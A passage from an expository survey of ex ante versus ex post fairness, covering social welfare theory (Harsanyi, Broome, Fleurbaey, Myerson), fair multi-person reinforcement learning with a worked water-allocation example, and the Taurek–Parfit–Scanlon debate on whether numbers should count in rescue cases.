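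Two people have one indivisible unit of health between them, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The best ex ante plan under Nash welfare is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then expects 7, for a product of 49. After the toss, a planner who considers only the actual result would give both units of money to the loser, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. If the planner still counts the chance each person had of winning, they keep to the plan, because changing it for this result alone would lower the product of expectations to 45.

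Many people would side with the loser here. An ex post planner can do this without breaking a promise by announcing before the toss that whoever loses the toss for health will get all the money. The expected geometric mean is then about 5.5, compared with 4.9 under the even split. Respecting the toss seems most convincing when nothing is left to share, as in Diamond's case, and least convincing when the planner could still help the loser.

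Harsanyi raised another objection in 1975, asking why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature", which already distributes talents and circumstances at random. Nobody thinks a government should reshuffle everyone's genes to make the result fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that their principle calls for a lottery only between options that society considers equally good, and that a past lottery, natural or artificial, may have left the options no longer equally good.

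But their model doesn't specify when to start counting past lotteries, and the result can depend on it. Suppose the count starts before birth, when each of the four residents, like Harsanyi's observer, had an equal chance of ending up on the hill. Each resident's expected welfare was then the average, which is highest under A. Every ex ante rule that favours raising everyone's expected welfare therefore picks A, however much priority it gives the worse off, and the hill resident is treated as having had her chance before she was born. A designer who uses ex ante evaluation therefore has to justify when the count starts as well as which formula to use.

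### What each position gives up

Harsanyi's theorem means that a planner cannot combine expected utility for society, the Pareto condition for prospects and any aversion to inequality. The philosopher John Broome tried to keep all three by describing the outcomes more fully. If Bob is treated unfairly when Ann gets the good without a toss, the unfairness is bad for Bob, so it belongs in his welfare. Suppose it lowers his welfare by 1. Giving the good to Ann then leads to (4, −1), a total of 3, while the toss still has an expected total of 4. A utilitarian can therefore prefer the toss and keep all of Harsanyi's premises.

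It is hard to say when a new description is legitimate. If a planner may redescribe any outcome whenever the axioms give an unwelcome result, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Broome's proposal explains why the toss might matter, but whoever supplies the numbers must still decide why unfairness lowers Bob's welfare by 1 and not by 0.1 or 3. The proof of Harsanyi's theorem also assumed that any outcome for one person could occur with any outcome for the other, which is hard to maintain when an outcome is "losing a fair toss to Ann". Finally, Broome's proposal covers only unfairness to individuals. A utilitarian who adopts it is still indifferent between the toss and the shared gamble, unless inequality itself also affects people's welfare.

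Epstein and Segal give up expected utility for society instead. They keep it for individuals, and they keep strong Pareto for prospects. In place of independence they put two conditions on any pair of lotteries that society considers equally good:

- Mixture symmetry: a one-third chance of the first and a two-thirds chance of the second is as good as the reverse.
- Randomisation preference: if someone prefers the first lottery and someone else prefers the second, an even chance of each is better than either.

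With continuity, these conditions hold exactly when society ranks prospects by an increasing quadratic function of expected utilities, under which the midpoint between two equally good lists is better than either. If the function also treats everyone alike and a common change of unit makes no difference, it has the form

W = λ · Σ uᵢ² + Σ uᵢuⱼ, where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j

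and λ is at least 0 and below 1. With λ at ½, giving the good to Ann scores 8 and tossing for it scores 12. As λ approaches 1, the ranking approaches the utilitarian one.

This leaves limited room for concern about inequality. With λ at 0, the most egalitarian setting, the water controller gives A a score of 660, the coin 552, B 528 and C 432, so it would choose A without a toss. The product of four people's welfares is not a quadratic function, so a designer who likes the Nash controller's coin cannot cite this theorem to support it.

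Fleurbaey's main objection is to ex ante egalitarianism in general. He imagines a change in the climate that will either help the far north and south at the expense of the tropics or do the reverse. In both cases the final distribution will be much worse than today's. If nobody's expected welfare falls, an ex ante egalitarian must call the change harmless, despite knowing that it will lead to an outcome they would call a catastrophe. The Nash controller's preference for the coin over B is a small case of the same problem.

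He therefore starts from dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it leads to a better result in every state of the world. He argues that an all-knowing observer who shared the planner's values would recommend the same prospect whatever the true state was, so the planner can choose it without knowing the state. He adds two weak versions of Pareto, one for prospects without risk and one for risks that everyone shares equally.

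These conditions lead to a formula that Fleurbaey calls the expected equally distributed equivalent. For each possible result, the planner finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it. Under Nash welfare this level is the geometric mean, so A is as good as 5.62 for everyone and C is as good as 6 for everyone. By dominance, the coin between A and C is as good as a coin between those two equal results. With the second coin, all the residents face the same risk, with an expected welfare of 5.81. Under Pareto for equal risks, the planner compares that figure with 6.26 for B.

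Fleurbaey gives up the full Pareto condition for prospects. Suppose Ann and Bob can toss for the good or have a certain 1.9 each. Both expect 2 from the toss, so both prefer it. Ex post maximin forbids it, because the toss is certain to leave one of them at 0. Fleurbaey defends this by pointing out that their agreement depends on ignorance. If they knew how the coin would land, one of them would object, and welfare economists normally give informed preferences more weight than uninformed ones. He concedes that someone who believes the world is truly indeterministic would not describe the situation before the toss as ignorance. One can also doubt that ignorance is a reason to overrule two adults who understand and accept the odds.

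Others would object to his condition on shared risks, because when everyone takes the same gamble, bad luck becomes a common disaster. Fleurbaey suspects that this worry is really about later generations, whom such a disaster might prevent from existing, but those generations should already be on the welfare list. A planner who avoids common disasters as an end in itself also has to concentrate risk on some people, which is hardly more equal.

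A more serious problem arises when only Ann takes a risk. Bob has 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have 2 for certain or toss a coin for 4.2 or 0.2. Her expected welfare from the toss is 2.2 and Bob is unaffected, so it seems reasonable to let her choose. But the toss lowers the expected minimum from 2 to 1.1. If Bob had 10 instead, the toss would raise the expected minimum from 2 to 2.2, so whether Ann may gamble depends on Bob's welfare.

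The dead face no risk, but a planner who applies this formula to everyone who has ever lived may still have to find out how well past generations fared before deciding on a flood barrier. The planner can easily leave the dead out, but then the ranking can change as people die.

Fleurbaey shows that repairing this is expensive. Suppose a subgroup may take an equal risk whenever it raises their expected welfare and everyone else's welfare is certain. Compare these prospects:

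| Prospect | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Ann gambles alone | (4.1, 2) | (0.1, 2) |
| They gamble together | (2.9, 2.9) | (0.9, 0.9) |

Ann's gamble gives her an expected 2.1, so it is better than the certain prospect. The certain prospect is better than the joint gamble, which gives each of them an expected 1.9, so Ann's gamble should be better than the joint one. But maximin ranks the joint gamble higher after heads (2.9 against 2) and after tails (0.9 against 0.1), so dominance requires the opposite. The same contradiction arises for any aversion to inequality if the differences between the gambles are small enough. Dominance and this one condition on subgroups essentially require the planner to use a weighted utilitarian sum, and they are weaker premises than Harsanyi's.

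A narrower condition, that the welfare of the dead must not affect the ranking, is slightly less restrictive. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) finds that an expected equally distributed equivalent can meet it only if the welfare function is utilitarian or takes a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's utilities stay within certain limits.

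The timing of a decision can also matter. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied rules that select one list of utilities from all those a planner could bring about. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be wet or dry. In wet weather the planner can choose utilities of (4, 0) or (1, 1) for Ann and Bob, and in dry weather (0, 4) or (1, 1). An egalitarian who waits for the weather chooses (1, 1) in both cases. An egalitarian who plans ahead by expected welfare chooses (4, 0) for wet weather and (0, 4) for dry, because Ann and Bob then each expect 2. A utilitarian makes those same choices before or after the weather is known.

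Myerson proved that only utilitarian rules satisfy both Pareto optimality and linearity, which requires the result to be the same whether the planner decides before or after the uncertainty is resolved. He then weakened linearity to concavity, under which planning ahead may change the result but must not lower anyone's expected utility. A rule that satisfies concavity, Pareto optimality and the requirement that dropping unchosen options changes nothing must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. Nash welfare is neither, and it meets the other two conditions, so it must sometimes violate concavity. Suppose wet and dry weather are equally likely. In wet weather Ann gets 10 units and Bob gets none, and in dry weather the planner divides 2 units between them. A Nash planner who waits gives them 1 each if it is dry. One who plans ahead gives both units to Bob, because Ann may get 10, and this lowers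 her expected welfare from 5.5 to 5.

Myerson's theorems make it hard to defend a compromise between total utility and equality by saying that everyone gains from planning ahead, though they don't establish when a planner should decide.

| Position | Expected utility for society | Pareto for prospects | Concern for inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | Keeps | Keeps | Gives up |
| Broome | Keeps | Keeps | Only as a harm within someone's welfare |
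| Epstein and Segal | Gives up | Keeps | Keeps, for expected welfare |
| Fleurbaey | Keeps | Only in special cases, such as risks that everyone shares equally | Keeps, for final results |

### Two objectives in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns a policy by trial and error over many runs, or episodes. The total discounted reward that a person receives in one episode is that person's return, G. A designer who wants a fair policy can maximise either of two quantities:

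- W(E[G]), the welfare of expected returns, which is the ex ante objective.
- E[W(G)], the expected welfare of returns, which is the ex post objective.

If W is concave, as the geometric mean is, the ex post figure cannot exceed the ex ante one, because a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). A policy can therefore look much fairer ex ante than it does in any actual episode.

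Fan and colleagues give a version of Diamond's case. One policy produces returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always produces slightly less than (0.5, 0.5). The first policy ranks higher ex ante because the Nash welfare of its expected returns is 0.5, but its Nash welfare is 0 in every episode. They choose the ex post objective to avoid calling such a policy fair.

Their algorithm is unusual in this respect. By their account, earlier work on the generalised Gini function and on concave welfare functions, including Nash welfare, maximised the welfare of expected returns. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) also applies the minimum, the Gini function and the Nash product to people's value functions. Since a value function is an average over chance, all three are ex ante objectives. "Nash welfare" can thus refer to different goals in different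 papers, so a designer who borrows an algorithm should check whether it takes the expectation before or after applying the welfare function.

One reason to prefer the ex ante objective is that it is easier to optimise. Expected returns are sums of occupancy measures multiplied by known rewards, so when the model is known, standard optimisation methods can find the best policy. For the expected Nash welfare of returns, an ex post objective, Fan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best policy in every problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof uses a deterministic problem in which the agent meets a series of indivisible items and gives each one to somebody. This is already hard when each person's utility is the total value of the items they receive. Lotteries make the problem easier ex ante because a 50% chance of an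 item counts as half the item, but an ex post planner rejects that equivalence.

Mandal and Gan also prove that the ex ante Nash policy guarantees each person at least 1/n of the value they would have under the maximin policy. For the four water residents, the maximin policy is C, so each is guaranteed at least 1.5. The coin flip between A and C easily meets this guarantee in expectation, giving the hill resident 3.5, but she gets only 1 if the coin lands on A.

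How much this matters depends partly on how often the agent repeats the episode. If a delivery company's agent serves a different district first each day, customers can expect their luck to even out over a year, so the ex ante objective describes their experience fairly well. When a town builds only one pipeline, there are no later rounds in which residents' luck could even out.

The golden rule limit of Nashed and colleagues also uses expected values. At a tolerance of 0.5, it forbids both A and C, so the controller may not toss a coin between them. But it would permit the controller to open a faulty valve that jams with equal probability in the position for A or for C, because opening the valve leaves each valley resident's expected welfare at 8 and lowers the hill resident's from 4 to 3.5. The controller may therefore open the valve even though doing so is certain to produce one of the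 two results it may not choose.

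## Choices that unfold over time

Suppose the water controller must choose among A, B and C again next year, and each resident's welfare is the total over both years, without discounting. The order of the choices makes no difference to the totals, so there are six possible plans:

| Plan | Each valley resident | Hill resident | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A twice | 20 | 2 | 62 | 2 | 16,000 |
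| A and B | 18 | 4 | 58 | 4 | 23,328 |
| A and C | 16 | 7 | 55 | 7 | 28,672 |
| B twice | 16 | 6 | 54 | 6 | 24,576 |
| B and C | 14 | 9 | 51 | 9 | 24,696 |
| C twice | 12 | 12 | 48 | 12 | 20,736 |

A has the highest sum for one year, and A twice has the highest sum for two. B has the highest Nash welfare for one year, but over two years Nash welfare is highest with A in one year and C in the other. If only the totals count, B twice is worse than A and C together, which give the valley residents the same 16 and the hill resident 7 instead of 6. A controller that maximised Nash welfare in each year separately would still choose B twice.

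Repeating a single option gives a product of at most 24,576. To reach 28,672, the controller must do something different in the second year, so it has to keep track of the year or of its earlier choice.

### Why the Bellman equation fails

The Bellman equation adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows. This works for the sum because whatever the residents have already received adds the same amount to every remaining option, so the controller can ignore it. *gTLO* (2022) calls this additivity a basic assumption of the Bellman update and notes that nonlinear functions generally lack it.

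Under Nash welfare, the best choice for the second year depends on the first. B is best if the second year is judged alone, C is best after a year of A, and A is best after a year of C. Maximin also depends on the past, although the table doesn't show this because C is the best next choice in every case it covers. If emergency deliveries had given the hill resident 10 in the first year and each valley resident only 1, A would bring everyone to 11, while C would leave each valley resident at 7.

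A planner that works backwards, as the Bellman equation allows, would choose B for the second year because it has the best one-year product. For the first year, it would then compare 23,328 for A, 24,576 for B and 24,696 for C, and choose C followed by B. It misses the best plan because it rules out A and C for the second year before considering what the residents would already have.

The same dependence can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with the generalised Gini function in which the best policy from the first state includes an action that no longer looks best when the agent reaches the second. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. If the water controller plans A then C, but after the first year considers only later outcomes, it switches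 to B. The totals are then 18 and 4, and their product of 23,328 is lower than if it had chosen B twice.

### Memory or a coin

Whether the controller needs a memory depends on whether it evaluates expected totals (ex ante) or the totals that actually result (ex post). If it tosses a fair coin between A and C each year and remembers nothing, the expected totals are 16 and 7, the same as under the best plan. Siddique and colleagues (2020) prove more generally that if a welfare function rises with people's expected totals, some policy that uses only the current state and chance is as good as any policy with a memory. This is because expected totals depend only on how often the controller takes each action in each state, and a random policy without memory can reproduce those frequencies.

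Ex post, tossing a coin each year does worse than the plan, because half the time the coin lands the same way in both years and the result is A twice or C twice. The expected geometric mean is 12.32 for the coin, compared with 13.01 for the plan and 12.52 for B twice.

A controller that tracks only the year can carry out the plan when it decides both years, but not when chance decides the first. Suppose a faulty valve sets the first year to A or C with equal probability. A controller that records which one occurred can choose the other in the second year and always reach 13.01, while one that tracks only the year does best by choosing C, which gives 12.51 on average.

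Fan and colleagues show how large this gap can become. In a version with four households, chance first gives one of them a unit of reward, and the agent then gives a unit to any three. An agent with memory leaves out the household that already has one, so everybody ends with 1. Without memory, the agent leaves out the right household only one time in four. Otherwise somebody ends with nothing, and Nash welfare is zero. The expected score is therefore 1/4, or 1/n with n households, compared with 1 for the agent with memory.

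Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) explain in *AETDICE* that the two objectives call for different kinds of algorithm. For the ex ante objective, the benefit of an action depends on everyone's expected totals under the whole policy, so the planner must optimise the policy for all states together. For the ex post objective, the agent needs a record of past rewards.

### Adding the record to the state

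The usual remedy, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes, is to make the sum of past rewards part of the state. "Year two" becomes "year two, with 10 each in the valley and 1 on the hill". Kim and colleagues then replace the reward for each step with the increase in welfare it brings:

new reward = W(past total + reward) − W(past total)

If W is the geometric mean, choosing A in the first year earns a reward of 5.62. After that choice, C earns 7.39 in the second year, B earns 6.74 and A earns 5.62. The new rewards for choosing A and then C add up to 13.01, which equals the welfare of the two-year totals, so the Bellman equation works again.

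The drawback is that the number of states grows over time. After ten years of choosing among A, B and C, there are 66 possible records, and after a hundred years there are 5,151. Kim and colleagues point out that in general the accumulated reward can take any value in a continuous range, so no table can list every state. Their algorithm therefore approximates the best policy from a fixed set of recorded data.

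Fan and colleagues avoid the larger table with a compromise. Ordinary Q-learning stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state and corrects it after every step. Their version, Welfare Q-learning, stores a separate estimate for each person. The agent adds these estimates to what each person has received so far and picks the action whose totals give the highest welfare. The estimates themselves ignore past rewards, because they assume that later actions will maximise the welfare of future rewards alone.

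In the water example without discounting, the table's totals are estimated on the assumption that B will follow the controller's first choice. They are (18, 4) for A, (16, 6) for B and (14, 9) for C, where the second number is the hill resident's. The controller chooses C, which has the highest product. In the second year it adds the 6 that everyone already has and finds that A now gives the highest product. The estimate that B would follow was wrong, but the controller still reaches the best plan because it counts what everyone has already received.

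The correction can also come too late. Suppose an agent acting for Ann and Bob can take one of two routes. The left route gives them (8, 0) and then a choice between (4, 4) and (0, 8). The right route gives them (7, 7) and ends. The table is calculated as if (4, 4) will follow on the left, because (0, 8) on its own has a product of zero. The left route is therefore listed as (12, 4), a product of 48, and the agent goes right, where the product is 49. Going left and then choosing (0, 8) would have given (8, 8), a product of 64.

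Fan and colleagues accordingly don't claim that the result is guaranteed to be optimal. They do claim that the table always converges, arguing that each update brings any two tables closer together by at least the discount factor. This argument seems to fail when two actions are nearly tied. Suppose one table estimates (4, 1) and (2, 2.01) for two actions, and another estimates (4, 1) and (2, 1.99). The tables differ by only 0.02, but the update to the first table uses (2, 2.01) and the update to the second uses (4, 1), which are far apart. The algorithm may still converge in practice, but the argument doesn't prove that it must.

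A designer may not know in advance how much weight the worse off should get, so Siddique and colleagues (2026) train one neural network on many sets of Gini weights and let the user choose the weights afterwards. One version adds accumulated rewards to the state, and another also randomises. To show why past rewards matter, they give an example in which two people have received 10 and 0, and the choice is between adding (0, 10) and adding (5, 5). With weights of 0.8 for the worse off and 0.2 for the better off, the future rewards alone score 2 and 5, which favours the even split. The full totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so giving everything to the second person is better.

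Their proof that memory improves fairness shows only that the best policy with a memory is at least as good as the best without one. This is true of any objective, since an agent can ignore its memory. For expected totals, the 2020 result implies that memory adds nothing if the agent may randomise. In their experiments, the version with a memory generally scored higher than the plain one, possibly because an agent that doesn't randomise can use its memory to alternate, as the water controller does with A and C.

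Another of the paper's results, that the set of policies which are best for some fixed weights always contains a fair one, depends on randomising. Without it, the result fails for the options (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), because (4, 4) can be best under the Gini function but not under any fixed weights. A coin toss between the two unequal options restores the result, but only for a designer who is content with fairness in expectation. A related limitation, listed in the paper, is that its method may miss some efficient policies.

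### Learning the model and scaling up

An agent that doesn't know how its actions change the world has to learn while its mistakes affect people. Mandal and Gan measure the resulting loss as regret, the total difference in welfare between the best policy and the policies the agent used over all the episodes so far. Their algorithm keeps a set of models that fit the data, plans as if the most favourable one were true, and uses the results of each episode to narrow the set.

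The table gives the proven bounds, omitting logarithmic and constant factors, for n people, S states, a actions, H steps per episode and T episodes. Each person's reward per step is between 0 and 1.

| Welfare of expected totals | The algorithm's regret is at most | No algorithm can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | n · H^(n+1) · S · √(aT) | n · (H/2)^n · √(SaT) |
| Minimum or generalised Gini | H² · S · √(aT) | √(HSaT) |

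Regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes, T, so quadrupling T halves the average shortfall per episode. The bound for Nash welfare also grows exponentially with the number of people, n. With four people and ten steps (H = 10), n · H^(n+1) is 400,000, while H² is 100.

Much of that difference comes from the units. Each person's total can be as high as H, so the Nash product can reach H^n, which is 10,000 here, while the minimum can reach only 10. As a share of these maximums, the Nash bound is only n times as large as the bound for the minimum. The Nash bound becomes a serious problem when the best achievable product is far below H^n, because a shortfall that is small relative to H^n may then exceed that product.

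Planning for a large community is hard even when the model is known. Tu and colleagues study weakly coupled processes, in which only a shared limit on resources connects the members' separate processes. For example, each household might have its own tank, while one repair crew serves the whole valley. A linear program can find the best policy under the generalised Gini function, but twenty households, each with ten possible tank levels, have 10²⁰ joint states.

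The problem is much easier if the members are identical. Suppose the best utilitarian policy gives one household 10 and another 4. Assigning the two roles at random gives each an expected 7 without changing the total. No Gini score can exceed the average, so the randomised policy is optimal for every choice of Gini weights. The planner can therefore maximise the sum, provided that it treats households in the same condition alike. It also needs to track only the number of households at each tank level, which reduces the 10²⁰ states to about 10 million.

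The result doesn't cover the water example, because the hill resident's position differs from the others'. Even identical households do equally well only in expectation, and one may do much worse than another in the actual run.

### How much of the past to remember

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose a record that fades. At each step, the agent multiplies person i's old record by a factor γₚ between 0 and 1 and adds what the person has just received:

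Zᵢ(now) = γₚ · Zᵢ(before) + uᵢ

The agent considers only the present step when γₚ is 0, and gives all rewards so far equal weight when γₚ is 1. For any value below 1, the record cannot exceed the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γₚ, so the range of states does not grow however long the process runs. A past reward loses half its weight in about 7 steps when γₚ is 0.9 and in about 69 when it is 0.99.

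They tested the idea in a simulation with ten recipients and two indivisible resources per step. Two recipients always had needs between 0.8 and 1, while the other eight had needs drawn between 0 and 1. A recipient's utility from a resource equalled their need, so an agent that considered only efficiency would keep serving the same two. The agent's reward weighted the change in welfare at 0.9 and total utility at 0.1, with welfare measured as either the minimum or the Nash product. Episodes lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps, and each setting had ten runs of a million training steps.

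Agents with a full record learned fair policies in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they did no better than agents without any record. Agents with a fading record still learned fair policies at 10,000 steps. A factor of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, but maximin required 0.99, perhaps because the minimum changes only when the worst-off recipient's position does, so the agent gets feedback less often.

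A million steps allow 10,000 episodes of 100 steps but only 100 episodes of 10,000 steps, so less varied training may have contributed to the failure. It can't fully explain it, because the agents with fading records had the same number of episodes. The full record also used raw totals, which grow with time. A designer using maximin could subtract the lowest total from everyone's, which would make the numbers smaller and keep the gaps between people. The experiment therefore gives a good reason not to train a network on ever-growing totals, but a weaker reason to forget the past.

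### Moments, periods and whole lives

Forgetting some of the past may also be fairer than remembering all of it. Kumar and Yeoh imagine that one item is available per step and that Alice is the only participant for ten steps before Bob joins. A maximin agent with a full record then gives Bob the next ten items. Kumar and Yeoh think this may be unfair to Alice, because she took nothing from Bob while he was absent. If the agent discounts past items with γₚ at 0.9, Bob gets the next five items before Alice gets another.

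Their case for fading records draws on psychological evidence that people give less weight to distant events and forgive old wrongs more readily, but this doesn't show that people ought to do so. If Bob had been present all along and the agent had ignored him, a fading record would cancel half of what it owed him just because time had passed. The formula treats the latecomer and the neglected participant alike because it records what people received, not whether they had a claim to more. Kumar and Yeoh themselves consider a full record especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where correcting past disparities is important.

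In reinforcement learning, the designer often sets the period over which outcomes should be fair by choosing the length of an episode. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the ex post objective when the outcome of each episode matters and the ex ante objective when the average over many episodes matters. But the ex post Nash controller chooses B every year if an episode lasts one year, and alternates between A and C if an episode lasts two.

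Rawls's point about the separateness of persons supports a long period. The hill resident herself benefits from the good year that follows her bad one, so under the plan she doesn't suffer for somebody else's gain. Over a whole life, a person could reasonably accept many such exchanges.

This works only if later welfare makes up for the earlier loss. A year at 1 might ruin her health or force her to leave, and a 6 the following year would then come too late. Totals also leave out how people fare each year. If two people take turns at 10 and 1, each has 11 after two years, as they would with a steady 5.5, but one of them is badly off every year. A designer can combine the two concerns by setting a minimum for each year and comparing the options that meet it by their totals. With a minimum of 2 per year, A is forbidden, and Nash welfare favours B in one year and C in the other, for totals of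 14 and 9.

A longer period doesn't always help the worse off. Suppose the present supply ran for ten years and gave each valley resident 80 in all and the hill resident 40. If the controller includes these totals in its record and picks the option with the highest Nash product each year, it chooses A three years in a row. Nash welfare responds to proportional changes, and because the hill resident already has 40, a year at 1 leaves her total only slightly lower in proportion than a better year would. Maximin with the same record would choose C every year.

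Discounting future rewards raises a separate problem, because it makes people who are served late look worse off than they will be. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, 10 units of welfare in twenty years count as 1.2 today. The consequences depend on the welfare function:

- Under the sum, her 10 units justify a sacrifice of no more than 1.2 from someone today, so discounting works against her.
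- Under maximin, she appears to be badly off and gets priority. She would need 82 units in twenty years to rank level with someone who gets 10 now.
- Under Nash welfare, discounting makes no difference if she gets all her welfare on the same date under every option, because it multiplies all her numbers by the same amount.

When the options differ in timing, discounting can change how Nash welfare ranks them. In the two-year water example, A then C and C then A are equally good without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the products are 23,374 for A then C and 23,288 for C then A, so the controller chooses A then C and the hill resident gets her better year second.

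A designer can avoid discounting by using each person's long-run average reward. If Ann and Bob take turns receiving 10, starting with Ann, both average 5, but with a discount factor of 0.9 their totals are 52.6 and 47.4. Siddique and colleagues (2020) show that, if the agent can always get from one recurring situation to another, the best policy for average rewards doesn't depend on where it starts. They also prove that a policy trained with discounting comes close to the best average score as the discount factor approaches 1. But a finite delay doesn't change a long-run average. A household that waits twenty years for water has the same average as one that gets it at once, even though twenty years may be a large part of its members' lives.

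## Larger against smaller groups: numbers, claims and equal voice

Rawls objected that the utilitarian sum ignores the separateness of persons. Some philosophers go further and think a decision-maker should compare people one at a time, without combining their gains and losses at all. They disagree about whether the number of people on each side then matters.

### Taurek's case against counting

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined someone who owns a small supply of a life-saving drug. Six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. Most people think the owner should save the five unless there is a special reason not to, such as a promise to David. Taurek disagreed, and his main argument has two premises:

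1. If the drug belonged to David, he would do nothing wrong by taking it himself and letting the five die.
2. If David may choose the outcome that is best for him, anyone without special obligations may take his side and choose it too.

It follows that nobody has a duty to save the five instead of David. Many people would allow the drug's owner to save David if he were the owner's friend, but Taurek thought that a real duty to save five lives could not disappear because of that preference. An army doctor who owed the drug to five soldiers would still owe it to them even if he preferred to save someone else.

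Both arguments assume that different people's losses do not add up to a greater loss for anyone. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more than he would. Similarly, however many people have minor headaches, none of them suffers the pain of a migraine. Taurek would save five objects from a fire rather than a sixth of the same value as each of them, because he would care about the total value saved, but with people he cared about what each loss means to the person who suffers it.

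An owner who cares equally about all six people would then have no reason to favour either side. Taurek would toss a coin to give everyone a 50% chance, and would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one. In *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, Doggett (2009) reads Taurek as permitting the coin toss, not requiring it.

Taurek treated publicly owned resources differently. In his example, a coastguard captain has to choose between rescuing a large group at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people in the south. Taurek accepted that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he based it on an agreement among the ship's owners. If they don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of saving the larger group gives each of them the best chance of rescue. This reason fails if the southerners already know where they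 live, because they would be paying for a ship that always goes north first. The water controller similarly distributes a shared supply, and the hill resident knows that she lives on the hill.

### Parfit's reply

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected the inference that if David may keep the drug, a bystander may give it to him instead of to the five. Most people think we may give some priority to our own lives and limbs. Parfit called this permission agent-relative because it allows each person to favour themselves but does not allow others to favour that person. David may keep the drug because he would die without it, whereas a bystander would lose nothing by giving it to the five.

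The difference is clearer when the losses are unequal. Suppose a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life. On Taurek's view, a bystander who could easily do either may also save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepted this, but Parfit could think of nobody else who would. Parfit answered the argument about friendship similarly. The death of someone we love is a heavy loss to us, so it might release us from a duty that we would have if everyone were a stranger.

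Parfit also thought that adding up suffering makes sense. One person can judge that fifty headaches would be worse than a migraine, even though she never feels all fifty at once. If fifty people have one headache each, nobody feels the total, but there is still about as much suffering. Taurek could reply that this larger amount of suffering does not matter more morally, but he would then have to accept that a million people in pain is no worse than one person in pain.

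Taurek claimed that saving the larger group fails to show equal concern. Parfit replied, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." He still saw some value in giving everyone a chance. When one life is at stake on each side, a coin toss gives both people a chance without reducing the number saved. When one life is at stake against five, he thought the likely loss of life from a coin toss outweighed the value of the chance.

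Parfit's reply to the argument from David's permission is convincing, but his last remark does not settle the dispute, because a coin toss also treats the six people alike by giving each the same chance. He must also claim that equal concern gives a rescuer more reason to help a side each time another person joins it.

### The tie-breaking argument

T. M. Scanlon tried to justify that claim without adding up losses, and Frances Kamm has defended a similar argument. Doggett illustrates it with Alan, who needs a whole dose of medicine, and Bob and Christine, who need half a dose each:

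- If only Alan is in danger, the rescuer must save him.
- If Bob is in danger too, his claim balances Alan's, so the rescuer may save either.
- If Christine joins Bob and the rescuer may still save either side, she can complain that her presence has made no difference.

Scanlon concluded that Christine's claim must break the tie, so the rescuer must save her and Bob. This suits his theory because the complaint comes from one person, and contractualists of this kind want to justify principles to individuals one by one, as Otsuka explains in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*. But Christine's claim is no stronger than Alan's, and it breaks the tie only because Bob is on her side. Otsuka therefore objected in 2000 that the argument relies on Christine's and Bob's combined claims.

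Doggett denies that Taurek's view ignores Christine. Her presence means that the rescuer may save her, and must do so if they save Bob. Suppose Bob and Christine are on one island and Alan is on another. If a fourth person, Diane, joins Bob and Christine, the rescuer still goes to their island under Scanlon's rule, but that doesn't show that Diane counts for nothing. Scanlon therefore has to say that Christine makes the wrong kind of difference on Taurek's view, and Doggett thinks this assumes that the rescuer must save the larger group. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes a later remark by Scanlon that he had never thought he had solved the problem of aggregation.

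### A coin, a weighted lottery or the larger group

Jens Timmermann proposed a lottery for a rescuer who can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. Each person has one ticket, and if Bob's or Christine's ticket wins, the rescuer saves both. Adding Christine raises her side's chance from 1/2 to 2/3, so she can't complain that she made no difference. Scanlon thought the lottery unnecessary, because a rescuer who has already given weight to every claim has no further reason to use chance. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, argues that numbers can matter without always requiring us to save the larger group.

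| Rule | Chance for Bob and Christine | Chance for Alan | Expected survivors, 2 against 1 | Expected survivors, 50 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 25.5 |
| Lottery by group size | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 49.04 |
| Always the larger group | 1 | 0 | 2 | 50 |

With n people against one, the lottery saves (n − 1)/(n + 1) fewer expected lives than always saving the larger group. This difference is less than one life, however large n is. The coin toss saves (n − 1)/2 fewer expected lives, which is 24.5 when n is 50. Someone who rejects the coin toss because it loses far too many lives could therefore still accept the lottery, although with n = 50 the single person's chance of being saved would be only 1 in 51.

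Each rule also maximises a familiar function of people's chances of survival. If Bob and Christine have a chance p of surviving, Alan has 1 − p. Maximin maximises the smallest chance, which gives p = 1/2. Nash welfare maximises the product p · p · (1 − p), which gives p = 2/3. The utilitarian sum is highest when p = 1. As in Diamond's case, the lotteries appeal only to someone who values a fair chance as well as the result.

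### Equal voice in a repeated choice

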